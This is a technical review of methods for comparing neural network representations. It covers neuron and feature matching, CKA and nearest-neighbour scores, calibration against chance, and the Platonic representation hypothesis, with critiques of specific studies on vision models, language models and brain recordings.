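### When a low neuron score hides shared features

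A low neuron score is compatible with at least three relations between two networks:

| Relation between the networks | Neuron match | Linear fit | Match of recovered features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same features, perpendicular directions, rotated axes | Low | High | High |
| Same features, different overlaps | Low | Low | High |
| Unrelated features | Low | Low | Low |

Only the last column distinguishes the second relation from the third. A researcher therefore needs to know that the recovered features are real and the recovery is stable before concluding that superposition hides shared features.

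Good scores on standard SAE tests don't establish that the features are real. Shi, Li and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues, in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several tests. Shi, Li and colleagues also note that recovering a feature's value can succeed where identifying its direction is impossible.

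Longon and colleagues used SAEs with random weights to control for the larger number of features and their sparsity. But for soft matching, they compared a random SAE on one network with a trained SAE on the other, which doesn't show how well two random SAEs would match. Using random SAEs on both networks would better test how much agreement comes from the images and the networks' shared design.

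Even real features can match poorly if the two SAEs divide them differently. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse a case in which one SAE has a single feature and the other splits it into several, each active on different inputs. If n parts carry equal shares of the squared activation, the cosine similarity between the original feature's activations and those of any one part is 1/√n. Longon and colleagues derived the same reduction for neurons that mix n features. An SAE that separates mixed features can therefore still lower the scores by the same amount if it splits those features into parts.

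Splitting could also explain the fall in ResNet50's intermediate layer, without any assumption about how much superposition the layer has. Suvorikova and colleagues treat Longon and colleagues' soft matching as a special case of their own method, in which every SAE feature counts equally. Suvorikova and colleagues instead weight features by their average squared activation, so that many weak, rarely active features can't dominate the score.رepeating the ResNet50 comparison with this weighting would show whether the fall persists.

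SAE features also change with the training seed, even on a single model, as Gerasimov and colleagues found for GPT-2. A layer that stores many features may need a larger dictionary, and larger dictionaries can be less reproducible. Peng and colleagues trained pairs of SAEs with different seeds on a text-embedding model. They found that 91.8% of features matched for dictionaries of 512 features, 87.0% for 4,096 and 54.5% for 32,768, although the largest dictionaries also had twice as many features active at once.

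Training two SAEs on each ResNet50 network and measuring their agreement in both layers would test this directly. If SAEs on the same network agree much less in the intermediate layer than in the deep one, the fall could be explained by SAEs recovering features inconsistently. If they agree equally well in both, it becomes more likely that the two networks really differ in the intermediate layer.

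The argument also assumes that networks arrange the same features differently. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for prominent features, because animals of different species have neurons with strikingly similar responses, from cells in the early visual cortex to cells that respond to faces. Longon and colleagues also note that networks might converge on similar arrangements. Researchers disagree about how much superposition real networks have. If neurons mostly represent one feature each, as Cammarata argues, superposition would hide less of the agreement between networks.

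The experiments with linear maps limit how differently language models could be packing their features. In the middle layers, Murphy and Brostow's maps worked well even for words not used to fit them. This would be hard to achieve if each model packed many more features than units along directions unrelated to the other model's. For these words and layers, rotated axes explain the poor neuron matches better than unrelated packing does.

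Yamins and Nayebi's theorem assumes that the networks' activations already match except for a linear map and a constant shift, so it doesn't apply to networks like U and V.

Liu and colleagues suggest superposition might also explain why larger models appear more similar to one another. If larger models store fewer features per unit, their similarity scores would be higher even if they shared no more features than smaller models do. Liu and colleagues didn't measure how the number of features per unit changes with model size, so their experiments don't test this explanation.

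## Similar geometry and the Platonic representation hypothesis

The best-known evidence that larger models are more alike comes from Huh and colleagues, who compared how networks arrange their inputs. They characterise a representation by its kernel, the table of dot products between the vectors that a network f gives its inputs:

K(i, j) = ⟨f(xᵢ), f(xⱼ)⟩.

The Platonic representation hypothesis is that networks trained with different objectives and on different data, including different kinds such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality".

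The Platonic representation hypothesis combines three claims: that the kernels of different networks already agree to some degree, that they agree more as models become more capable, and that they do so because they are approaching a kernel that reflects the world. The main experiments test the first two claims, and Huh and colleagues offer a mathematical argument for the third.

### The kernel that networks might converge on

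The argument concerns an idealised world made up of separate events. Each event has exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence, and neither loses any information. A network sees pairs of observations and learns to tell those that occurred close together in time from random pairs. Once perfectly trained, it satisfies

⟨f(a), f(b)⟩ = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together. If cats appear near sofas four times as often as coincidence would predict, the dot product for a cat and a sofa is log 4, or about 1.39, plus the constant. Sentences about cats and sofas describe the same events, so they occur together with the same probabilities. A network trained on sentences therefore learns the same kernel as one trained on photographs, apart from the constant.

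If two networks' kernels differ only by a constant, then rotating and shifting one network's vectors produces the other's. Balestriero and LeCun's later theorem about joint-embedding networks has much the same conclusion, and real captions violate the assumptions of both results. Huh and colleagues accept this limit and suggest that two networks can agree only as far as their data contain the same information. To test this, they shortened detailed captions to several lengths and found that language models agreed better with vision models when the captions were more detailed.

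*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that representations align across different kinds of data but rejects the claim that they converge on reality. It argues that representations cannot converge to a probability distribution over events because such a distribution is not a representation. This is a fair criticism of the slogan, but the formula specifies a kernel that a network could approach. Huh and colleagues present that kernel as only one candidate, and their main experiments compare networks with each other, not with the kernel.

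### The nearest-neighbour score

To compare two networks, Huh and colleagues list the k nearest neighbours of every input in each network and count how many the two lists share:

mutual nearest-neighbour score = (1/n) × Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k,

where N_X(i) and N_Y(i) are the neighbour lists of input i, and n is the number of inputs. The score is 1 if every list is the same in both networks. It ignores the order within a list, the distances to the neighbours, and everything about inputs that are not on the list.

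Huh and colleagues summarise their result as growing agreement about the distance between inputs, a broader claim than this score can test. They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend. They argue that CKA is too strict for their purpose, because it may not matter exactly how similar a network's representations of unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. When they restricted CKA to near neighbours, the trend became clearer as they reduced the number of neighbours.

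The first experiment in "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places, with k = 10. Models that could solve more of 19 classification tasks agreed more with each other than weaker models did. But about three quarters of the models were residual networks of modest size, many trained on synthetic images, so part of the trend could come from differences in training data.

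The second experiment compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair of models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. Language models that were better at predicting text had representations more similar to those of vision models. Language models with representations more similar to those of the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

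The highest scores in this experiment were about 0.16, meaning that the two models shared about 1.6 of every 10 neighbours, compared with about 0.1 of every 10 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences left to explain.

Agreement on broad categories alone could produce such a score. Suppose two networks sort the 1,024 inputs into the same 16 groups of 64, such as animals and buildings. Each network places the members of a group closer to each other than to anything else, but arranges them randomly within the group. Each input then has 63 candidates for its 10 nearest neighbours, and the expected score is 10/63, or about 0.16.

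### Why wider and deeper networks look more alike

Gröger and colleagues showed that a similarity score can rise with model size even if the networks have nothing in common. One reason is that larger networks tend to be wider. In a very wide network with random activations, the activation vectors for any two inputs are nearly at right angles, so each vector's dot product with itself is much larger than its dot products with the others. Two such networks therefore have similar kernels (tables of these dot products), with large numbers on the diagonal and small ones elsewhere.

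The CKA score expected by chance is on the order of d/n, where d is the number of units and n is the number of inputs. If both networks have d uncorrelated units of equal variance, it is about d / (n + d). The nearest-neighbour score expected by chance is k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours, and does not depend on d.

Depth also raises the score expected by chance when researchers compare all pairs of layers and report the highest score. Two networks with 10 layers each have 100 pairs, and the highest of 100 independent, normally distributed chance scores lies on average 2.5 standard deviations above their mean. A 25-layer network and a 40-layer network have 1,000 pairs, which raises the figure to 3.2. The effect is smaller in real networks because neighbouring layers resemble each other, but deeper models still have an advantage.

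Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with the following procedure:

1. Compute the score with the inputs correctly paired.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one network, so that a photograph of a cat might go with a caption about a bridge, and compute the score again. Repeat this a few hundred times.
3. Set a threshold τ that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect match stays at 1:

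calibrated score = (score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ.

If the study reports the score for the best pair of layers, each shuffled comparison must also use its own best pair, with the same shuffle applied to every layer. Calibrating each pair separately and then choosing the highest score would still favour deeper networks.

A hypothetical example shows how large the correction can be. Three pairs of networks, each with uncorrelated units of equal variance, process 1,024 inputs. Chance scores vary little with so many inputs, so the threshold is close to the average chance score.

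| Units per network | CKA by chance | Measured CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 4,096 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.30 |

The measured scores suggest that larger networks converge, but the calibrated scores are all the same. With k = 10, the chance level of the nearest-neighbour score is 10/1,023, or about 0.01, in all three rows, so calibration would lower a score of 0.16 only to about 0.15. Units in real networks are correlated, which usually makes the chance level of CKA lower than in this table.

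### What remained after calibration

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of images and captions with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which gave 204 pairs. For each measure, they correlated the similarity scores with the language models' capability:

| Measure | Correlation before calibration | After |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in sample-size correction | 0.65 | −0.01 |
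| Procrustes similarity (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest-neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The trends in the global measures became much weaker, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that networks are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. This claim is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis, which implies it.

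After the correction, all 204 pairs still had more global similarity than chance would predict, but this similarity no longer grew with capability. The main evidence from Huh and colleagues still holds, because it relied on shared neighbours rather than CKA.

Gröger and colleagues also tested whether the distances between nearby inputs are similar across models. They used a form of CKA that replaces each dot product with exp(−distance² / 2σ²), so when σ is small, only very close inputs count as similar. At σ = 0.1, the uncalibrated scores were near 1, but the calibrated scores were near 0 and most pairs of models scored no better than chance. They concluded that different models place the same inputs near each other, but not at the same distances.

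This test may not have been sensitive enough to support that conclusion. With such a small σ, almost every input is similar only to itself. Both tables then have ones on the diagonal and values near zero elsewhere, which leaves little to compare. With larger σ, the models agreed more than chance would predict, but this agreement did not keep growing with capability.

### Which inputs are close, and how close

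*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the score based on shared nearest neighbours differs from CKA in two ways. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Either difference could explain the weaker trend in CKA.

To separate them, the team added a global measure that ignores distances. A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links whose total length is as small as possible. The new score is the share of links that appear in both networks' trees:

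tree overlap = |T_X ∩ T_Y| / (n − 1).

After calibration, tree overlap generally increased with model size, as did shared neighbours. All 204 model pairs had more tree overlap than expected by chance. The two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. The team concluded that models converge on relations between inputs at both local and global scales.

However, the tree partly measures local structure. It always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and one link can do this for at most two inputs, so at least half of the links in any such tree connect nearest neighbours. A high correlation between the two measures therefore results partly from how the tree is constructed. The remaining links join separate groups of inputs, and an overlap score for those links alone would be a better test of the global claim.

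The team then made both measures sensitive to distance. They divided the distances in each network by a typical large distance and gave every shared neighbour or link the weight

w = exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ),

where D_X and D_Y are its lengths in the two networks. Here τ is a tolerance, unrelated to the threshold used in calibration. The smaller it is, the more closely the distances have to agree.

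| Tolerance τ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour score kept | Tree score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

You and colleagues acknowledge that the scores have to fall as the tolerance decreases. But the scores' increase with model capability also weakened, at both scales, which is more informative. The same happened when they used cosine similarity instead of distance, when they adjusted distances for the local shape of the data, and when they compared videos with text. This suggests that whether a measure uses distances matters more than whether it is local or global.

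Many pairs of models still scored above chance at strict tolerances, but this is not good evidence that their distances match. Shuffling the inputs removes most of the shared neighbours as well as any match in distances. Two models that share many neighbours can therefore score above the shuffled baseline even if their distances are unrelated. A better baseline would keep the shared neighbours and shuffle only their distances.

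At the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs were above chance on the neighbour score and 40.2% on the tree score. This gap may simply reflect the amount of data behind each score. With 1,024 inputs and k = 10, the neighbour lists have 10,240 entries, but a tree has only 1,023 links.

### Translating embeddings without paired texts

If two models arrange texts similarly enough, it should be possible to translate one model's vectors into the other's without knowing which vectors belong to the same text. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call this the strong Platonic representation hypothesis in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*. They limit it to models trained with the same objective on the same kind of data, and test it on text-embedding models.

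Without pairs, the method can use only the shape that the vectors form. The networks Square and Diamond show why this may not be enough. Eight rotations and reflections place Square's four points exactly on Diamond's, but only one matches the inputs correctly. The method can succeed only if real embeddings form a less symmetrical shape that is similar in both models.

The method, vec2vec, trains a network that maps vectors from both models into a common space and from there into either model. Training has four goals:

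- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector mapped into the common space and back to its own model should stay the same.
- So should a vector translated into the other model and back.
- The dot products between texts should stay the same after translation.

Jha and colleagues gave vec2vec one model's vectors for a million passages and another model's vectors for a million different passages. They then translated vectors for new passages and checked how often each was closest to the correct vector among 8,192 candidates. For models built on different pretrained transformers, the rate was 82% to 100%. It was about 0% for untranslated vectors and for standard matching methods, even though those methods had access to the correct set of target vectors.

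These accuracies are better evidence than the cosine similarities between translated and correct vectors. For one pair of models, vec2vec had an average cosine similarity of 0.87 and an accuracy of 95%, while a standard matching method had a similarity of 0.85 and an accuracy of zero.

Translation was less reliable further from the training data. On medical records, accuracy for models built on different transformers ranged from 1% to 60%. Translations into CLIP, which learned from images as well as text, were correct at most 35% of the time. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it from several starting points and kept the best result. When they removed the goal of preserving dot products, accuracy for the pair they tested fell from 91% to zero.

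This is stronger evidence for similar geometry than a high neighbour score, because vec2vec has to infer the correct pairing from the overall arrangement. It doesn't contradict the weak global trend that Gröger and colleagues found, because they compared language models with vision models and asked whether agreement grows with capability. It also doesn't show that a rotation relates the embedding models, because the translator is a nonlinear network and can bend the space as well as rotate it.

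### What recurs in 162 vision models

None of these scores identifies what the models agree on. Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, addressed this question with 162 vision models and 22,248 photographs of everyday objects. For each model, they made a table S of similarities between all the photographs, based on distances in its second-to-last layer. They then approximated the table with 50 dimensions:

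S ≈ WWᵀ, with no negative entries in W.

Each column of W is one dimension and contains every photograph's strength on that dimension. Photographs of animals might be strong on one dimension and photographs of round things on another. Two photographs are similar if they are strong on the same dimensions.

To find out which dimensions recur across models, Mahner and colleagues matched each model's 50 dimensions one-to-one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average squared cosine similarity to its partners, corrected for chance. Scores ranged from 0.0003 to 0.54. Even the highest score was well below the ceiling of 0.84, the median agreement between repeated decompositions of the same model.

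People who looked at the top photographs for each dimension found no recognisable pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, but in only 4% of the most universal ones. The most universal dimensions mainly separated categories of objects, with about 78% of their variance between categories. The shared part of the geometry therefore consists largely of distinctions between object categories, which fits the possibility that broad groups account for much of the agreement about neighbours.

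But within a typical model, the model-specific dimensions contributed about as much to the geometry as the universal ones. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much worse the rest approximated the similarity table. The size of this effect had almost no correlation (0.08) with how universal the removed dimension was.

A model's average universality also had almost no correlation with its size (0.08) or its ImageNet accuracy (−0.04). This is evidence against vision models steadily converging with scale, though it comes from a different measure and a single layer. The result may differ from the one for the 78 vision models because that group included many networks trained on synthetic images.

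These dimensions come from a table of nonlinear similarities, so unlike dictionary features, they need not correspond to any direction in a model's activations. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot recover features stored in superposition.

They also found that models with more universal dimensions were better at predicting activity in the visual cortex of macaques (correlation 0.74). Huh and colleagues had suggested that networks are becoming more like brains. *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* (Mineault, 2026) describes limits to this resemblance. Networks explain only about half of the variance in high-level visual neurons, a share that has barely changed in ten years, and image classifiers above about 70% accuracy tend to explain less. It is also harder to predict a network's units from brain activity than the reverse, which suggests that networks contain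 many dimensions that brains lack. Mineault notes that such dimensions barely affect measures weighted by variance.

Brains may resemble each other more closely. According to *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), different people's visual cortex responses have approximately the same geometry, and purely geometric transformations can translate one person's responses into another's.

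### From geometry to subspaces, neurons and features

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) describes the Platonic hypothesis as convergence on one representation "up to some transform". What similar geometry implies about neurons, subspaces and features depends on that transform and on whether the match is exact.

If two networks have exactly the same distances between all inputs, one network's representations can be rotated and shifted to match the other's. The networks therefore share a subspace but not necessarily any neurons, as with Square and Diamond.

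The same rotation turns any dictionary for the first network into a dictionary for the second. If the conditions that Garfinkle and Hillar gave for a unique sparse dictionary also hold, the two networks must have the same features. Without those conditions, separately trained sparse autoencoders can still learn different features, as they do even when trained on a single model.

Exact agreement about neighbours implies much less. If one representation spaces inputs along a line and another spaces the same inputs around a half circle, the inputs have the same neighbours in both, and even the same spanning tree, but no linear map turns the line into the half circle.

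When the agreement is only approximate, two layers can score very high even if one lacks features that the other has. CKA exceeded 0.99 for the two layers that shared only their ten high-variance units out of 100. The direction for a rare feature often has low variance, so a layer could lack that feature with little effect on the score.

Scores like those between language and vision models are much further from an exact match. Two models could share 1.6 of 10 neighbours by grouping inputs into the same broad categories, even if the details are unrelated. The score therefore does not establish that any particular subspace, neuron or feature is shared. Evidence for a shared subspace requires a map that works on new inputs, like the rotations Cheng and colleagues used to transfer facts between language models, while neurons or features have to be matched directly.

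## What happens when several measures are applied to the same networks

The neuron counts, fitted rotations and neighbour scores in the previous sections mostly come from different networks, so two results can differ because of the networks as well as the measures. A few studies apply several measures to the same networks and inputs.

### From permutations to rotations to linear maps

Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of image classifiers that differed only in random seed. They used ResNet18, ResNet50, VGG16 and VGG19 networks and the CIFAR-100 and ImageNet datasets. They compared each convolutional layer with the same layer in the other network, using every channel's value at the centre of the image. They fitted a permutation, a rotation and an unrestricted linear map between the two layers, and scored each by the average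 correlation between the mapped units and their targets.

All three scores were highest near the input and fell with depth. The linear map always scored highest and the permutation lowest. Replacing the permutation with a rotation raised the score more than replacing the rotation with a linear map, which added little. The lowest permutation score in each of the eight pairs was between 0.20 and 0.29. Kapoor and colleagues put agreement in the deeper layers above 0.5, which can only refer to rotations and linear maps. A rotation therefore seems to score at least 0.2 higher than a permutation in the weakest layers. The order was the same for copies of the language model Pythia-160M, with nearly identical scores for rotations and linear maps.

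Kapoor and colleagues conclude that the networks have similar geometry. Their score doesn't quite establish this, because it ignores differences in the scale of each unit, such as those between Square and Rectangle. The result does show that matching the networks takes little mixing of units beyond a rotation.

### Separating the explanations

Several things could create such gaps or raise all the scores together, and each needs its own control:

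| Possible cause | Control | Result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| A looser map fits chance patterns | Score the map on new inputs | The gap shrinks |
| The networks share a subspace but not its axes | Rotate one network at random | The one-to-one score stays the same |
| Inputs and architecture already create the agreement | Compare untrained networks | They score as high as trained ones |
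| The recordings are noisy | Record the same brain twice | The gap appears there too |
| Units mix the same features differently | Match recovered features on new inputs | Features match better than units |

A measure's flexibility in fitting can greatly affect its score. A linear map fitted on 5,000 images to predict one unit from 512 unrelated random units would reach a correlation of about 0.32 on those images and about zero on new ones.

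Kapoor and colleagues fitted each map on four fifths of the images and scored it on the rest, repeating this five times. Overfitting therefore can't explain why rotations scored higher than permutations. But overfitting may hide some of a linear map's real advantage over a rotation, as it may with the maps of Cheng and colleagues.

Superposition is also a poor explanation for the gap between permutations and rotations, because a rotation would not align two networks that packed the same features with different overlaps, like networks U and V. Different packing could account for some of the mismatch that remains in deep layers even after a linear map. Testing this would require matching features recovered from each network, as Longon and colleagues did with sparse autoencoders.

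### Rotating the units at random

To test whether the axes themselves match, Kapoor and colleagues rotated one network of each pair at random and computed the permutation score again. For the networks trained on ImageNet, the scores had these ranges across layers:

| Network | Original units | Rotated units | Advantage of original units |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 | 10–202% |
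| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 | 3–181% |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 | 22–81% |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 | 42–90% |

Kapoor and colleagues describe the last column as a drop in alignment, but a 202% drop would make a positive score negative, so the percentages must be relative to the rotated score. In one layer of ResNet18, the original units matched about three times as well as the rotated ones.

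The units' axes therefore match better than chance. But the scores after rotation are still far from zero, reaching 0.74 in one layer of ResNet50, so a permutation score of 0.7 without a rotated baseline is weak evidence of shared units.

The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-100, where it ranged from −3% to 64%. All four designs had a larger maximum advantage on ImageNet, which has ten times as many classes. This fits the theory of Yamins and Nayebi, which predicts that harder tasks force more units to match. But the two datasets also differ in image size and number of images, so difficulty may not be the cause.

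In copies of the vision transformer ViT-B/16, however, a random rotation left the permutation scores about the same, so the copies showed no sign of shared axes. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that the nonlinearity explains the difference. ReLU activations are never negative, and permutations are the only rotations that keep every non-negative activation vector non-negative. Vision transformers use a nonlinearity that allows small negative values.

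The result probably also depends on where the researchers measured the activations. They used each transformer layer's output vector for a special class token, which is part of the residual stream, where no nonlinearity acts on individual units. Gurnee and colleagues found their matching neurons among the hidden units of MLP layers, where a nonlinearity acts on each unit separately. The two results are therefore compatible, since transformers trained from different seeds could share some MLP neurons without sharing the axes of their residual streams.

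### Comparing untrained networks

A rotated baseline doesn't show whether training produced the agreement. Kapoor and colleagues tracked the rotation score through training and found that the first convolutional layers already agreed closely before training began. Training had little effect on this agreement and sometimes lowered it.

Simple algebra explains much of the agreement between early layers. The first layer of VGG16 has 64 filters, each of which computes a weighted sum of 27 numbers (three by three pixels in three colours). Almost any two random sets of 64 such filters span the same 27-dimensional space. A linear map can therefore turn the outputs of one untrained first layer, before the nonlinearity, exactly into those of another.

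An untrained network can score higher than a trained one. *Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* (2026) compared networks with recordings from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Untrained networks had a correlation of about 0.09 to 0.10 with the recordings. One pass through the training data with backpropagation, the standard training method, reduced the correlation from 0.102 to 0.011. After 40 passes, networks trained with any of four learning rules scored below the untrained baseline in all five seeds. Without that baseline, a small positive score for a trained network would have been misleading.

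Training raised agreement in the later layers of Kapoor and colleagues' classifiers, but mostly during the first pass through the data, long before accuracy peaked. Agreement between Pythia models peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens, then levelled off or fell slightly, while next-word prediction kept improving up to 300 billion.

Kapoor and colleagues think this challenges the contravariance principle, the idea that hard tasks have few solutions, so networks that solve them must have similar representations. They attribute most of the similarity to shared input statistics, architecture and early training. The timing supports them for rotations, but they did not follow the permutation score through training, so the axes could have aligned later. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem concerns networks that have already solved a task, so it can't be used to predict when their units start to match.

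### Noise in brain recordings

The gaps between measures look different when the comparison is between human brains. Kapoor and colleagues compared functional MRI recordings of four people who had viewed the same 1,000 photographs. The units are voxels, small cubes of tissue that each contain many neurons. Soft matching, which extends permutations to unequal numbers of units, scored almost as high as rotations, while linear maps scored substantially higher than both.

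Kapoor and colleagues infer that the voxels' axes are already well aligned and that brains differ by scaling and shearing. They suggest that individual anatomy or imprecise borders between brain areas could cause these differences.

Noise alone could produce the same pattern, as an invented example shows. Suppose two people have ten voxels each, and all twenty carry the same signal plus independent noise of equal variance. With many photographs, the three maps give these scores:

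| Map | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Best one-to-one match | 0.50 |
| Best rotation | 0.50 |
| Best linear map | 0.67 |

The linear map predicts each voxel from the average of the other person's ten voxels, and averaging cancels much of the noise. A rotation preserves the total variance, so it cannot remove noise this way. Kapoor and colleagues divided their scores by an estimate of the highest score that noise allows. But they used the same estimate for all three measures within each brain area, so the division did not change the ratios between the measures.

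Comparing two sets of recordings from the same person would help separate the explanations, because noise could create a gap between them but differences in anatomy could not. Image classifiers usually give the same activations each time they receive the same image, so this kind of noise can't explain the gaps between classifiers.

### Do interpretable directions recur more than single units?

In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) asked whether directions that mix several units are more universal than single units. They grouped photographs that produced similar patterns of activity and took the centre of each group as a direction. In an image classifier and several sets of brain recordings, the photographs that most strongly activated such a direction resembled each other more than those that most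 strongly activated a single unit.

To test universality, Klindt and colleagues used MRI recordings from the same collection as Kapoor and colleagues. They paired each voxel or direction in one person with its most correlated counterpart in another, across 1,000 photographs. The directions correlated better between people than the voxels did, and also better between two scanning sessions of the same person, across 88 photographs. The paper plots both differences but doesn't state their average sizes.

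They take the result as evidence that interpretable features transfer more easily between systems and that the brain might store such features in superposition. But a direction also pools many voxels, which reduces noise. In the example with ten voxels per person, the correlation is 0.50 between single voxels and 0.91 between the two people's averages, even though the underlying features are the same.

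The comparison between sessions suggests that noise matters. Both sessions measure the same voxels in the same brain, so the voxels' poor agreement must come from noise or changes over time. If directions agree better than voxels by as much between sessions as between people, noise could also account for most of the directions' advantage between people.

Another concern is how Klindt and colleagues transfer directions between people. They note that a group of photographs found in one person can define a direction in another, by averaging the second person's responses to those photographs. If the same photographs are then used to compare the two directions, some agreement is automatic. Suppose both recordings are pure noise, with 1,000 independent voxels and 88 photographs, and a group contains 10 photographs. In each recording, those 10 would score high on the direction because it is the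 average of their own responses. The photographs' scores on the two directions would have a correlation of about 0.9.

Choosing the best partner from many candidates also inflates the scores of single voxels, but by less. With 88 photographs, the best of 1,000 unrelated voxels would have a correlation of about 0.34. Longon and colleagues avoid this by choosing partners on one set of images and measuring their correlation on another. Doing the same here for both voxels and directions would remove both kinds of automatic agreement. Shuffling the photographs between groups would then show whether meaningful groups transfer better than arbitrary ones.

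Klindt and colleagues found that directions were easier to interpret than units even in untrained image classifiers, so some of the gap in trained classifiers comes from the images and the architecture rather than from learned features.

### Which measures separate model families

Soft matching, rotations and linear maps can also lead to different conclusions about which networks resemble each other. In *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, Wu, Saha and colleagues applied seven measures to 35 vision models trained on ImageNet. The models belonged to six families: supervised and self-supervised convolutional networks, supervised and self-supervised transformers, and two hybrid designs, ConvNeXt and Swin. Self-supervised models learn from images without labels. The researchers mostly compared the models' second-to-last layers.

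For each measure, the researchers calculated how clearly it separates the families:

d′ = (average similarity within families − average similarity between families) / typical spread of the scores.

| Measure | d′ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| Linear CKA | 3.91 |
| Soft matching | 3.59 |
| Rotation (Procrustes) | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | 2.09 |
| Projection-weighted canonical correlation | 1.55 |
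| SVCCA | 1.02 |

Among the three measures that fit a map between units, those that allow a more flexible map separate the model families less. A researcher who used only linear prediction would find the families relatively hard to tell apart and might conclude that they share a representation. RSA and soft matching separate the same families much more clearly.

d′ measures how well a similarity score distinguishes families, so it can be high even when the families have a lot in common. For example, d′ is 4 if similarity averages 0.90 within families and 0.80 between them, with a spread of 0.025.

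Overfitting doesn't explain the weak separation under linear prediction, because Wu and colleagues scored all three fitted maps on new images. They leave open whether it reflects content that the families share, limits imposed by the task, or an insensitive measure. They did not score the two measures based on canonical correlation on new images, and they dropped both from their comparison of brain areas because the large number of voxels had inflated the scores.

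Combining all seven measures with Similarity Network Fusion raised d′ to 12.42. This method repeatedly strengthens links between models with similar neighbours and weakens isolated links. That sharpens clusters by itself, so part of the increase may come from the method rather than the additional measures. Wu and colleagues compared the method with a plain average of the scores, but applying it to RSA alone would be a better control.

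The fused scores also changed which models looked alike. RSA roughly separated convolutional networks from transformers. After fusion, self-supervised ResNets were closer to self-supervised transformers than to supervised ResNets.

Khosla and Williams also found that the results depended on the measure when they compared four image classifiers with human MRI recordings. Linear prediction ranked the models similarly in all three of the brain's high-level visual pathways. Soft matching ranked the two convolutional networks above the transformers in the ventral pathway, which supports object recognition. Khosla and Williams regard this as an advantage of soft matching, because the ranking agrees with what neuroscientists expect.

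The results from ViT-B/16 suggest another explanation for the convolutional networks' lead. If the axes of a transformer's last layers are arbitrary, soft matching will give the transformer a low score even when it contains the same information as the brain. Randomly rotating the representations of all four models before matching would test this. If the convolutional networks then lost their lead, the lead would have come from their axes.

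The high d′ of CKA is also ambiguous. *Dogs aren't Cars* argues that CKA mixes agreement about categories with agreement about individual images, and that categories dominate when the images cover many of them. In an earlier example, CKA exceeded 0.99 for two layers that shared only their ten high-variance units. If such units only separated categories, CKA within a single category would be close to zero. Among the vision models in *Dogs aren't Cars*, those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA with one another. Computing CKA within single categories would show how much models agree about individual images.

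### Retesting a claim about robust networks

Researchers can also test an existing claim of universality by changing the measure. In 2022 Jones and colleagues proposed that adversarially robust networks learn similar representations regardless of architecture or seed. These networks are trained on images altered slightly to cause errors, and the size of the alterations determines how robust they become. Their evidence came only from ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA.

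Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, repeated the test with CKA and three other measures: Procrustes similarity, the overlap between lists of ten nearest neighbours, and a measure of the overall shape of the data. On the full ImageNet dataset, similarity increased with robustness under all four. However, some of the measures gave lower overall similarity than Jones and colleagues had reported.

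The trend was much less consistent on other data. On CIFAR-10 and a 100-class subset of ImageNet, only neighbour overlap increased significantly with robustness. Overall similarity was high on the ImageNet subset but not on CIFAR-10. In this case, the training data affected the conclusion more than the choice among these four measures. But all four are unaffected by rotations, so the retest cannot show whether robust networks share units.

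The test images can matter as much as the training images. Kapoor and colleagues kept the same ImageNet classifiers and the same measure but switched to 17 kinds of altered images, such as sketches and silhouettes. The early layers still agreed about as well as before, but the later layers agreed less, especially on images that the networks classified poorly.

Klabunde and colleagues also compared the robust networks' predictions. As robustness increased, their predictions on ordinary images agreed less often, even on the full ImageNet dataset, where their representations became more similar. If these networks were universal in a strong sense, agreement should have increased.

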